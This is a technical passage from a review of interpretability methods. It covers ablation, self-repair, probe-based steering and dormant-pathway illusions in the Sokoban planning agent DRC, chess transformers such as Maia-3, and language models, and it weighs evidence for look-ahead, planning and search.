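These falls are relative to the original network's solve rate, not percentage points. If the original network solved 80% of levels, a relative fall of 57.6% would leave 34%, whereas a fall of 57.6 percentage points would leave 22%. The paper describes the results as a percentage drop compared with the original network. Elsewhere it equates a 100% drop with solving no levels, which also fits the relative reading.

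The first and last rows are a poor comparison because clearing 59 channels removes more than clearing 37, whatever the channels contain. When the numbers are equal, clearing path channels still does about four times as much damage. Even this comparison is imperfect because path channels might have larger activations, so clearing them would disturb the network more.

The experiment measures how much DRC depends on stored values, so the network may still need the other channels even though clearing them has little effect. Eight of them hold the next action, and the final layers read the move from four of these. The network recomputes that information at every step, so clearing its stored value should do little harm.

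Taufeeque and colleagues also used mean ablation to decide which parts of the network they could leave out of their analysis. The forget gate controls how much of an internal memory each layer keeps, and replacing the gate with its average value lowered the solve rate by only 2.66%. Doing the same to the memory itself, called the cell state, lowered the rate by 21.28%. When they replaced the hidden state, or any of the three remaining gates, the network solved no levels. This shows that the network can't play without these parts, but it doesn't show what they compute.

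### Maia-3 at nineteen skill levels

Maia-3 is a family of chess transformers that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict the moves people play in online games. The players' Elo ratings are part of the input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert. It represents a rating k by mixing two learned vectors,

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A researcher can therefore change the level of play without changing any weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study which heads matter at different levels. The network has 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each. Litman removed the outputs of the 128 heads one at a time, at 19 Elo settings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of one particular move changed.

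The moves were forks of the king and queen by a pawn, bishop, knight or rook, with 500 positions for each piece. To summarize the results, Litman computed a centre of mass,

COM = Σ_l l · m_l / Σ_l m_l,

where m_l is the total size of the score changes from removing the heads in layer l one at a time. A higher value means that the heads that matter are deeper in the network. The main results use only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every Elo setting.

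| Forking piece | Positions | Shift in COM from Elo 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 ± 0.04 layers |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 ± 0.04 layers |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 ± 0.04 layers |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 ± 0.03 layers |

For all four pieces, the centre of mass moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in Elo. When Litman shuffled the Elo labels within each position 1,000 times, the shuffled data did not produce shifts this large (p < 0.001).

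The shift can happen without the early heads contributing less. L2H8 contributes roughly equally to forks at every level, between 0.5 and 0.75 on the network's score. The contributions of L5H2 and L7H12 to knight forks grow four- to eightfold, and at Elo 2500 they account for 30% of the total. Suppose a network has only two relevant heads, one in layer 2 that always contributes 0.6 and one in layer 5 whose contribution grows from 0.1 to 0.8. Its centre of mass would move from layer 2.4 to 3.7 even though the early head had not changed.

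As Elo rises, all moves seem to shift to deeper layers, with an additional shift for forks, especially knight forks. The network gives forks more probability at higher settings, but greater confidence in good moves doesn't seem to explain the whole shift, because moves that become less likely also shift deeper. The centre of mass moves 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper for the best alternative to the fork and 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper for blunders that leave a piece undefended.

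The additional shift doesn't seem to depend on the length of the solution. In labelled puzzles, the solution shifted deeper than the best other move by 0.15 layers for mates in one and 0.12 layers for mates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. So using deeper layers at higher skill is not in itself evidence of longer look-ahead.

### A head with the wrong label

An ablation can correctly identify an important head and still lead a researcher to misdescribe it. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, an earlier study of the 5-million-parameter Maia-3, Litman removed heads in positions where the best move was a knight fork. Removing L5H5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. Without L5H5, the fork was no longer the model's first choice in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head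 was removed.

The other heads served as a control for general damage, but every fork in the test was also a knight move, so the test couldn't distinguish a fork detector from a head that responds to knight moves. In the sequel, *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman removed L5H5 in 250 positions with pawn forks, and the fork's score barely changed (+0.10). Removing it did lower the scores of good knight moves that weren't forks, and it raised the score of bad knight moves that attacked nothing by 0.78. Litman now describes L5H5 as a head that grades knight moves and mainly suppresses pointless ones.

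Litman found this mistake by testing the head on moves that shared only some features with the original ones. No other replacement value would have revealed it, because the damage to knight forks was real. Testing on partly similar moves would also be useful for Leela's piece-movement heads, which Jenner and colleagues tested only on difficult puzzles.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can also produce a false negative when removing an important component does little harm because other components make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the model's answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured the total change in the score.

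For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Removing an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Some later layers of another kind, which had been lowering the answer's score, lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain these results because the model was trained without it.

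In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

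To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head twice and compute

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it alone.

Removing a backup head has a small effect when the network is intact and a large one after the three heads it backs up have been removed, while removing an irrelevant head has a small effect in both cases. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew separated the known backups from other heads with an ROC AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing. The best measure that used only the intact network reached 0.665. The AUC fell to 0.40 when the three heads removed first were replaced by other sets of three that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

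The word "backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They varied the strength λ of a signal inside four language models that judged statements true or false. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite answer. For most of the later components they tested (68 of 81), the contribution to the correct answer followed a straight line,

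E(λ) = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component always opposes the signal, and its contribution rises as the signal weakens. For example, with own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 once the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup even though its response never changed. An ordinary ablation tests only one value of λ, so it can't distinguish this steady response from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues could distinguish them because they fitted their lines at three strengths and then predicted the results at two others fairly well.

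These results come from language models, but Leela and Maia-3 are also transformers and might compensate in similar ways. In Maia-3, compensation could bias the centre of mass towards the later layers, because many layers can make up for the loss of an early head but almost nothing can make up for the loss of one in the last layer. This bias would explain the shift with skill only if compensation also changed with Elo. Litman's second measure, which involves no ablation, makes that explanation less likely. It records the depth at which a fork first reaches 75% of its final score, and that depth also increases with Elo.

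Compensation might also hide part of L12H12's importance in Leela. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing L12H12 can't change L12H17's output, but L12H17 might already carry some of the same information. L13H3 is one layer later, so it could already carry some of that information or change its output when L12H12 is removed. Cruz found that both of these heads can carry information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target. A researcher could zero the attention weight between those squares in L12H12, then measure whether zeroing it in the other two heads does more damage than it does when L12H12 is intact.

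## Steering: pushing a representation and predicting the result

Steering tests a prediction about what a network will do after an edit, not just whether it will play worse, which almost any disturbance can cause. Suppose a Sokoban agent is about to push a box up, and an edit should make it push the box right instead. If the edit merely disrupted the network, the agent might still change its move, but only about one in three of the changed moves would be to the right. A prediction about a whole route is even less likely to come true by chance, since a disrupted agent will often fail to solve the level.

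A successful edit is evidence that changing the representation is sufficient for the new behaviour, not that the representation is necessary.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used such edits to test a probe on Othello-GPT, the transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves. Their probe was a small neural network that read the contents of each square from the activations. To change a white disc to a black one, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square was black. If Othello-GPT used this internal board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the changed board. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and would otherwise partly undo the change. Edits in Sokoban face a similar problem, since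 DRC receives the real board as input again at every step.

### Two ways to calculate an edit

Both teams that steered DRC used linear probes, but they calculated their edits differently. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weight vector. To make the network represent a square as class k, such as "the agent will step here from the left", they take the 32 numbers g that one layer stores at that square and compute

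g′ = g + w_k.

The probe scores class k by w_k · g, so the edit raises this logit by ‖w_k‖², whatever it was before.

Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, set a target α for the logit and make the smallest change that reaches it. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weight vector for the chosen class, the edit is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

The difference α − h·p is how far the logit falls short of the target. Moving along p closes the gap with the smallest change to h, because movement at right angles to p leaves the logit unchanged. If the logit is already above α, the edit does nothing.

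Take h = (1, 2), p = (2, 0) and a target logit of α = 10. The logit starts at 2, which is 8 below the target, and ‖p‖² is 4. The smallest edit adds (2, 0) × 8/4 = (4, 0), which gives (5, 2) and a logit of 10. Plain addition of p gives (3, 2) and a logit of 6. If h is (−4, 2) instead, the smallest edit again gives (5, 2), but plain addition only raises the logit from −8 to −4.

When a probe has several classes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the logits of the other classes to zero. Suppose p stands for "right" and the only other class is "up", whose weight vector is (1, 1). The last column shows the probability that the probe assigns to "right", not the probability that the agent goes right.

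| Edit | Activations | Logit for "right" | Logit for "up" | Probe's probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Plain addition | (3, 2) | 6 | 5 | 73% |
| Raise "right" to 10 | (5, 2) | 10 | 7 | 95% |
| Also set "up" to 0 | (5, −5) | 10 | 0 | over 99.9% |

The last edit makes the probe's prediction almost certain, but it moves the activations about four times as far as plain addition does. A larger edit is more likely to produce values that never occur in normal play. Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values of α could make the agent act at random, while low values often had no effect.

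### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested their edits on levels they designed to have a short and a long solution. Without an edit, the agent takes the short one. In the first type of level, the agent starts away from the boxes and can walk to them by either of two paths. In the second type, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes.

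In each edit, the researchers add the vector for NEVER to every square on the short route, at every step of the episode. They also add a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it. The vectors come from the agent-direction probe for the walking levels and from the box-direction probe for the pushing levels. An edit succeeds only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

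As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same length. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five probes.

| Edited layer | Agent path: trained probe | Agent path: random vectors | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
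| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors do much better than the random ones in almost every comparison. The clearest result is for box routes at layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever work. The weakest is for box routes at layer 1, where the trained vectors lead by only 25 percentage points.

#### Why random vectors sometimes work

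A success rate of around 30% is high for vectors with no intended meaning, and the design of the levels probably explains much of it. Each level offers two solutions, and most of the edited squares lie on the short one. A random vector could work without meaning "never" if it makes those squares look blocked or disrupts whatever the network had stored there, because the long route may then be the only complete plan left.

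Some random vectors also point partly in the right direction by chance. In 32 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.18 in magnitude, and it is positive half the time. So a random vector often carries a weak version of the NEVER signal, which the edit repeats on every square of the short route at every step.

The large standard deviations fit this account. The same random vectors go into all 200 levels of a type, so one set can succeed on most levels and another on almost none. For example, success rates of 0, 0, 5, 44 and 90% would give about the mean and standard deviation in the table for agent paths at layer 3. With only five random probes, that mean is uncertain by about 17 percentage points, but the trained vectors' success rate is 71 points higher. The levels are also not fully independent tests, because each set of 200 consists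 of 25 designs in eight rotated and reflected versions.

None of this explains why random vectors almost stop working for boxes at layer 3. A better control would add trained vectors with the wrong meaning, such as "left" where the long route requires "down". These would resemble the network's usual activations as closely as the correct vectors do, so any difference in success would have to come from what they represent.

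#### Stronger edits, fewer edits and better play

Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits and the number of edited squares on the long route, from none to three. Very weak and very strong edits failed more often than moderate ones. Editing more squares helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong, probably because the combined edits pushed the activations too far from normal.

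When the researchers left out the NEVER vectors on the short route, success fell much more for agent paths than for box routes. They suggest that DRC plans the agent's path mainly by avoiding squares, and relies less on avoidance when it plans box routes.

The edits also appear to change more than the next move. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan that the probe decodes after four steps follows the long route, although they edited only the first square of that route. Adding the probe's own vector to a square changes what the probe decodes there, but changes on the other squares have to come from the network's own computation.

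In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make the agent play better. In each level, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto the near target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't finish the level. DRC fails all 200 of these levels, although it solves most of them if the researchers make it wait a few steps before moving.

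The researchers marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, the near box as one that would be pushed out of the way, or both. With these edits, the agent solved levels it otherwise always failed. General damage is a less plausible explanation for better play than for worse play, but a random disturbance could still stop the agent from making the one bad push. This experiment therefore also needs random vectors as a control.

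At layer 2, marking the entrance worked very well, but marking the box did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the entrance. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so a later edit to the agent's path comes too late to change the plan for the box. They did not trace the mechanism, so this explanation is a guess.

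### Single moves on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on standard hard levels, where the move an edit is meant to cause may ruin the agent's position. At a given step, they edited the activations for the square where the box or the agent stood and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. They did this for four kinds of probe and searched for the best α for each. The next-box probe marks the box that the agent will move next, and the next-target probe marks the target that will next receive a box.

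| Probe | F1 (%) | Best α | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 30 | 49.3 ± 2.0 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 10 | 7.1 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 0.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 40 | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 15.1 ± 2.5 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 30 | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 13.2 ± 2.0 |

The average effect is the share of all 24,000 attempted edits that worked. An edit that made the agent always pick one of the other three directions at random would score 33%. The box-direction edits score clearly higher. The other three effects are so small that general disruption might account for some of them, and a random-vector control would show how much.

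The next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, but editing with it has a slightly smaller effect. Both probes are far more reliable for predicting their labels than for controlling the agent through edits, so their F1 scores would have been poor evidence of what the network uses.

#### What the best-case figure adds

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box-direction edits seemed to fail when they would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it would later need to leave. They therefore also calculated a best-case effect by trying all three alternative directions in each of 8,000 positions and counting a position as a success if at least one edit worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

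Three attempts will succeed more often than one, whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt had the same independent chance q of working, at least one would work with probability

1 − (1 − q)³.

Putting in the four average effects gives 87%, 20%, 16% and 13%, close to the reported best-case figures of 82.5%, 20.7%, 15.1% and 13.2%. The higher scores in the last column alone are therefore not evidence that the network resists harmful edits. Excluding deadlocks lowers the best-case score a little, so the calculation doesn't rule out such resistance. A direct test would compare success rates for safe and harmful directions from the same positions.

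Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another reason for the failures. They edited the activations for only one square, so those for the other squares still encoded the old plan, and the contradiction may have disrupted the network. When they stopped editing after forcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### Why the two studies rank the representations differently

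Bush and colleagues steered DRC more reliably with agent directions than with box directions. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose experiment differed in several ways, found that box directions had seven times the average effect of agent directions.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Designed to have two good routes | Standard hard levels |
| Edited squares | The whole short route and the start of the long one | The current square |
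| Repetition | Throughout the episode | Tested step by step |
| Edit | Add the probe's vector | Smallest change that reaches α, with other classes at 0 |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action changes as intended |

The success of an edit probably depends heavily on the type of level. In Bush and colleagues' walking levels, the agent chooses its path before it reaches any box, and both paths lead to a solution. On a hard level, the agent often has to stand in a particular place to make its next push. An edit that sends it elsewhere conflicts with the plan for the box, and the network may follow that plan instead.

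An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues supports this. They built a small level with one box and two equally good paths. Without edits, the agent walked three steps right, then turned back and went left. When they marked either path with agent-direction edits on the first step, the agent consistently followed it. The network and the probe were the same as on the hard levels, so neither can fully explain the low score there. But this was a single level, and the researchers marked several squares instead of one.

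The NEVER vectors are another likely cause. Without them, Bush and colleagues' agent edits lost much of their success, while their box edits lost less. Taufeeque and colleagues set the competing logits to zero on the current square but did not mark a whole route as one to avoid. If DRC plans walking mainly by marking squares to avoid, their test would miss much of what agent directions do.

Differences in how often the edits are repeated and how success is defined could raise or lower the success rates. Repeated edits should raise Bush and colleagues' rate because they keep the network from returning to its old plan. But to succeed, their agent must also complete the level, and for a box route it must walk around the box and push from the correct sides. In the hard-level test, a single push in the intended direction would count as a success even if the agent could not have finished the route.

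The edit method is unlikely to explain the reversal by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed their more precise edit to get any causal effect on hard levels, so the method affects the size of the effects, but they used it for both representations. The two teams also trained separate networks and defined the agent label differently. Bush and colleagues label the direction from which the agent arrives at a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues label the direction in which it leaves. The direction in which the agent leaves is closer to its next action, so this difference alone gives no reason to expect a weaker effect.

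The disagreement also shrinks when the edits are compared with random vectors. At layer 3, Bush and colleagues' agent edits beat the random vectors by 71 percentage points and their box edits by 76.5. At the other two layers, the agent edits still beat the random vectors by more than the box edits do.

The differences were measured, but these explanations are conjecture because nobody has changed one feature of the design at a time. A simple start would be to run both edit methods on both sets of levels with the same network. On the hard levels, the researchers could also score agent edits separately for steps when the agent pushes a box and steps when it only walks.

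### Editing channels directly

Editing along a probe's weight vector usually changes many channels, including some that may only correlate with the label. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues instead took the network from the 2024 study and edited channels they had identified by inspection. They ran the network for 10,000 steps and counted how often an edit could make the agent take an alternative action.

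| Edited representation | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, stored on every square | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next action, stored on the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The two probe scores are the best-case effects from the earlier study. The next-action channels score highest, as expected, because the final layers compute the agent's move from them. Editing these channels confirms what they do but provides little evidence about planning.

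Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes have less effect because they also put weight on channels that are spuriously correlated with future moves. The agent scores support this better than the box scores. Switching from the probe to the channels more than doubles the effect for agent directions but adds only 3.8 percentage points for box directions, where the margins of error overlap. The comparison is also loose because the probe scores come from hard levels, while the later paper mostly uses medium-difficulty ones.

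They say agent channels scored lower because these channels affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included steps when it was. They also found that an agent channel can copy its plan from a box channel, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. So during a push, the box channels could overwrite an edit to the agent channels.

If agent edits always worked during walking and never during pushing, a score of 53.2% would mean the agent was walking on about 53% of the tested steps. Counting the walking steps would be an easy check on this explanation. It would also help explain the gap between the two probe studies, because Bush and colleagues' agent edits act mostly while the agent is walking.

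### Editing the board in a chess transformer

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a chess network's representation of the current board in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the move sequences of 94 million online games, without giving it any board positions. It writes each move as a starting square followed by a landing square, and 99.9% of the moves it recommends are legal. For each square, a linear probe reads which piece, if any, is there.

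To test the probe, they tried to remove from the model's internal board the piece on the square that the model ranked first for its next output. They subtracted the probe's vector for that piece, scaled to half the length of the model's normalized activations. They then added up the probability the model gave to outputs that were legal on the board without the piece.

With the probe's edit, the model gave an average of 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered boards. The baseline is the unedited model, which gave 41.0% on the same boards, so the edit raised the figure by about 48 percentage points. The unedited model typically gave about 60% of its probability to its top move, which became illegal when the piece was removed, but its other choices mostly remained legal.

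Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, leaving the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's edit. Random edits had much less effect here than in the Sokoban experiments, perhaps because this model has 768 activations per layer instead of 32 per square, so a random vector overlaps less with any particular direction. The test also requires one change to one output, whereas Bush and colleagues repeated their random edits over many squares and steps.

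Even so, the score doesn't show that the model computed the full consequences of the missing piece. If an edit only suppressed the most probable move and left the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, nearly all the remaining probability would fall on legal moves. A stricter test would check whether the model assigns probability to moves that become legal only when the piece is gone, such as a rook move through the square it occupied.

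In one example from Davis and colleagues, White moves a pawn to e4 and Black moves one to d5, and the model gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. The researchers added and subtracted four vectors to change the model's representation of the board, putting that pawn back on d7 and moving another black pawn from e7 to e5, so that White's e4 pawn had no legal move. The model then gave 76% of its probability to moving the pawn on d2 and almost none to moving the pawn on e4.

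#### Sparse autoencoders

Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept, so that they can edit it without affecting others. Their autoencoders expanded each layer's 768 activations to 12,288 features.

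The researchers derived edits from these features in two ways. They trained a linear probe on the features and translated its weights back into the model's activations. They also subtracted the average features of positions without a given piece on a square from the average features of positions with it. Both methods reached a legal probability of only about 41%, barely above the score with no edit. Because the test used over 400,000 samples, the improvements are statistically significant, but they are too small to matter in practice.

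The autoencoder probes were also much worse at reading the board. At best they matched the accuracy of the ordinary linear probe at layer 3, well before the layers where that probe is most accurate. Steering may therefore have failed because the autoencoder's features never captured the pieces well. Davis and colleagues similarly suggest that the autoencoder learns to reproduce activations efficiently, but nothing in its training makes its features match pieces and squares. Other autoencoders might do better.

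#### Where to edit

A preprint version of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) states that edits to the chess transformer work best at layers before those where the probe is most accurate, and that edits to deeper layers make illegal moves more likely. The published article does not list this among its main findings.

The mismatch is reversed in DRC. Bush and colleagues' one-square probes read both agent and box directions best at layer 2, but their long-route edits worked best at layer 3. An early edit leaves more layers to compute its consequences but also more layers that could correct it, and which effect is stronger may differ between networks.

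### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Even a precise and successful edit can mislead, because changing activations along one direction can produce exactly the predicted behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their argument concerns patching that replaces only the part of the activations along a chosen direction, but it also applies to steering.

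A small example, close to their own, shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has three activations, a, b and c, and x is 1 if a box should move right and 0 otherwise. The network always sets

a = x, b = 0, c = x,

and the later layers compute the output 2b + c. The first activation, a, carries the information, but the later layers ignore it. The second is dormant, which means that it would affect the output but never varies. Only c does the work.

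Now a researcher chooses the direction (1, 1, 0). A probe that reads a + b along this direction recovers x perfectly. To test the direction, the researcher takes a run with x = 0, where the activations are (0, 0, 0), and patches in the value along this direction from a run with x = 1, where the activations are (1, 0, 1). The patch changes the activations to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, as if the box should move right.

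The researcher would conclude that the network uses the information along (1, 1, 0), but this direction has no effect on the output in normal operation. The patch made b nonzero because a differed between the two runs. Patching only a would leave the output at 0, as would patching only b, which is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the language model GPT-2 small as well as in their mathematical example. They do not reject all edits along single directions, and they present a case in which other evidence supports the direction they found.

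In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can also cover explanations researchers would consider intuitive and desirable, so using it as a test would rule out good explanations along with bad ones. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

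The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the small example still shows that they are possible. How much they undermine the game results depends partly on how the researchers found their directions. Including b can help in a search for the direction that changes the output most. A probe is trained only to predict a label, and including b doesn't help with that because b never varies. The probe vectors used in Sokoban and chess should therefore be less prone to this problem, although real activations are rarely as neatly separated as a, b and c.

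Random-vector controls show that the direction of an edit matters, but they are not enough, because the direction (1, 1, 0) would also beat most random vectors of the same length if the researcher chose the sign and strength well. A better check is to compare the edited activations with those the network computes when the box really is about to move right. If the edit produces values far outside the normal range, it may be acting through a pathway that is usually dormant.

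Ablation can also help rule out a dormant pathway. A dormant activation is already at its usual value, so clearing it changes nothing, but clearing DRC's path channels did considerable damage. These channels include the box channels, and editing those also changes the agent's moves as predicted. A dormant pathway is therefore an unlikely explanation for the channel edits' effects. The evidence is less conclusive for the probe vectors, which also change other channels.

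## From a causal effect to a claim about look-ahead, planning or search

Editing DRC's path channels changes its moves, and corrupting what Leela stores at h4 makes it less likely to play the knight move. Both networks therefore use the information. These results alone don't show whether they use it to look ahead, plan or search, and each of those claims requires a different standard of evidence.

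### What each claim requires

A network looks ahead if it uses representations of specific future moves to choose its current move. To establish that Leela does this, the researcher has to show that the information at h4 is about the rook's future move and not just the current board.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2024. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network causally represents its plan if it passes two tests. Let z_t be the network's activations at step t, s_k a state that the game might reach at a later step k, and a_k the action the network takes there. For prediction, a simple model m, such as a linear probe, must be able to read the later actions from the present activations:

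a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average, for k > t.

For causality, if a researcher edits z_t and m then predicts a different plan, the network must go on to carry out that plan.

This definition suits a recurrent network such as DRC. In Leela, an edit made before the knight moves is gone by the time the rook should move, so Leela can look ahead but can't have a causally represented plan in this strict sense.

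For Bush and colleagues, planning also involves evaluation, so an agent that follows a stored plan without checking where it leads is not planning. Search, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, also requires the network to compare several plans, which may be incomplete, and select the one with the highest predicted value.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond a causal effect |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead | The information concerns a specific future move |
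| Causally represented plan | It predicts a sequence of later actions, and editing it changes those actions to match |
| Planning | The network keeps, changes or drops a plan because of its predicted consequences |
| Search | There are several competing plans, a value for each, and a step that selects the best |

### The dispute over search in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues used their probes to draw DRC's plan on the board at successive steps and ticks. In their examples, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, which they describe as parallelized bidirectional search. In one level, the agent first plans a short route for a box and then replaces it with a longer one because the short route is not feasible. In another, it changes the target it plans to use for a box. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs of evaluation, but they call this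 evidence qualitative, and the drawings don't show what caused the changes.

They also measured how plans develop with extra time by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' macro F1 rose for both agent and box directions. A search would produce this improvement, but so would a process that fills in a single route square by square, because an unfinished route gets a low score. The labels come from the agent's later actions, so a network that settled on a losing route and followed it would also score well.

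Bush and colleagues also compared, for each of 50 training checkpoints, the probes' F1 with the number of extra levels, out of 1,000 of medium difficulty, that the agent solved when given five steps to think. The two were strongly correlated, but any two abilities that improve during training tend to be. A stronger test would compare separately trained networks after the same amount of training, to see whether those whose plans the probes decode more accurately also benefit more from extra time.

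Taufeeque and colleagues found a link between plans and thinking time without comparing checkpoints. Their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The F1 of the box-direction probe averaged 51% at the start of such a cycle, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. It rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 otherwise. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of an episode eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. The agent seems to have learned to delay when its plan is poor.

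Waiting also leads to better play. The agent solves some levels only if it waits for six steps. Without waiting, it pushes the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early. This makes it less likely that the rising F1 only reflects growing commitment to a fixed route.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that DRC does not search. They saw it revise a plan, but found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared them. They tried to find the value of a plan with a probe, but failed. The benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A* had to expand to solve a level. They acknowledged that DRC might search in a different way from A*, and that most of their evidence was consistent with both search and heuristics that gradually improve a plan.

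The two teams agreed that DRC has a plan that affects its actions and improves with time, but disagreed about whether plans compete and whether the network evaluates them.

### How the weights build a route

In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the answer in the network's weights. Each path channel stands for movement in one direction, so the weights between these channels show how a plan on one square affects the plan on its neighbours. The network applies these weights as kernels, small grids that are the same everywhere on the board. The researchers describe a process with five parts:

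1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the input activate path channels on a few squares around the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** If the channel for pushing a box right is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right. A backward kernel extends routes the other way, from the target towards the box. Other kernels let a route turn, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.
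3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative values that prevent the route from growing past them.
4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels also spread negative values back along a route, so a dead end weakens the steps that led to it.
5. **Competing.** On each square, channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains.

Only channels for short-term plans compete. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is finished.

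The kernels contain part of a model of the game, although DRC was trained without one. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the negative values encode that a box can't enter a wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

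The researchers tested pruning on a larger level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the kernels are biased toward straight lines. It then turned right and ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall and weakened the route at the junction, which let the other branch grow and connect with the route coming from the box. When they made the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and its plan went through the wall.

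### What the weights settle

The example with two routes shows that DRC can represent competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them, which resolves one of the doubts from 2024. The kernels also confirm what Bush and colleagues inferred from the probes' output, that routes grow from both ends and in parallel. The network drops a route when it leads into a wall, and this pruning meets their standard for planning, at least for a single box.

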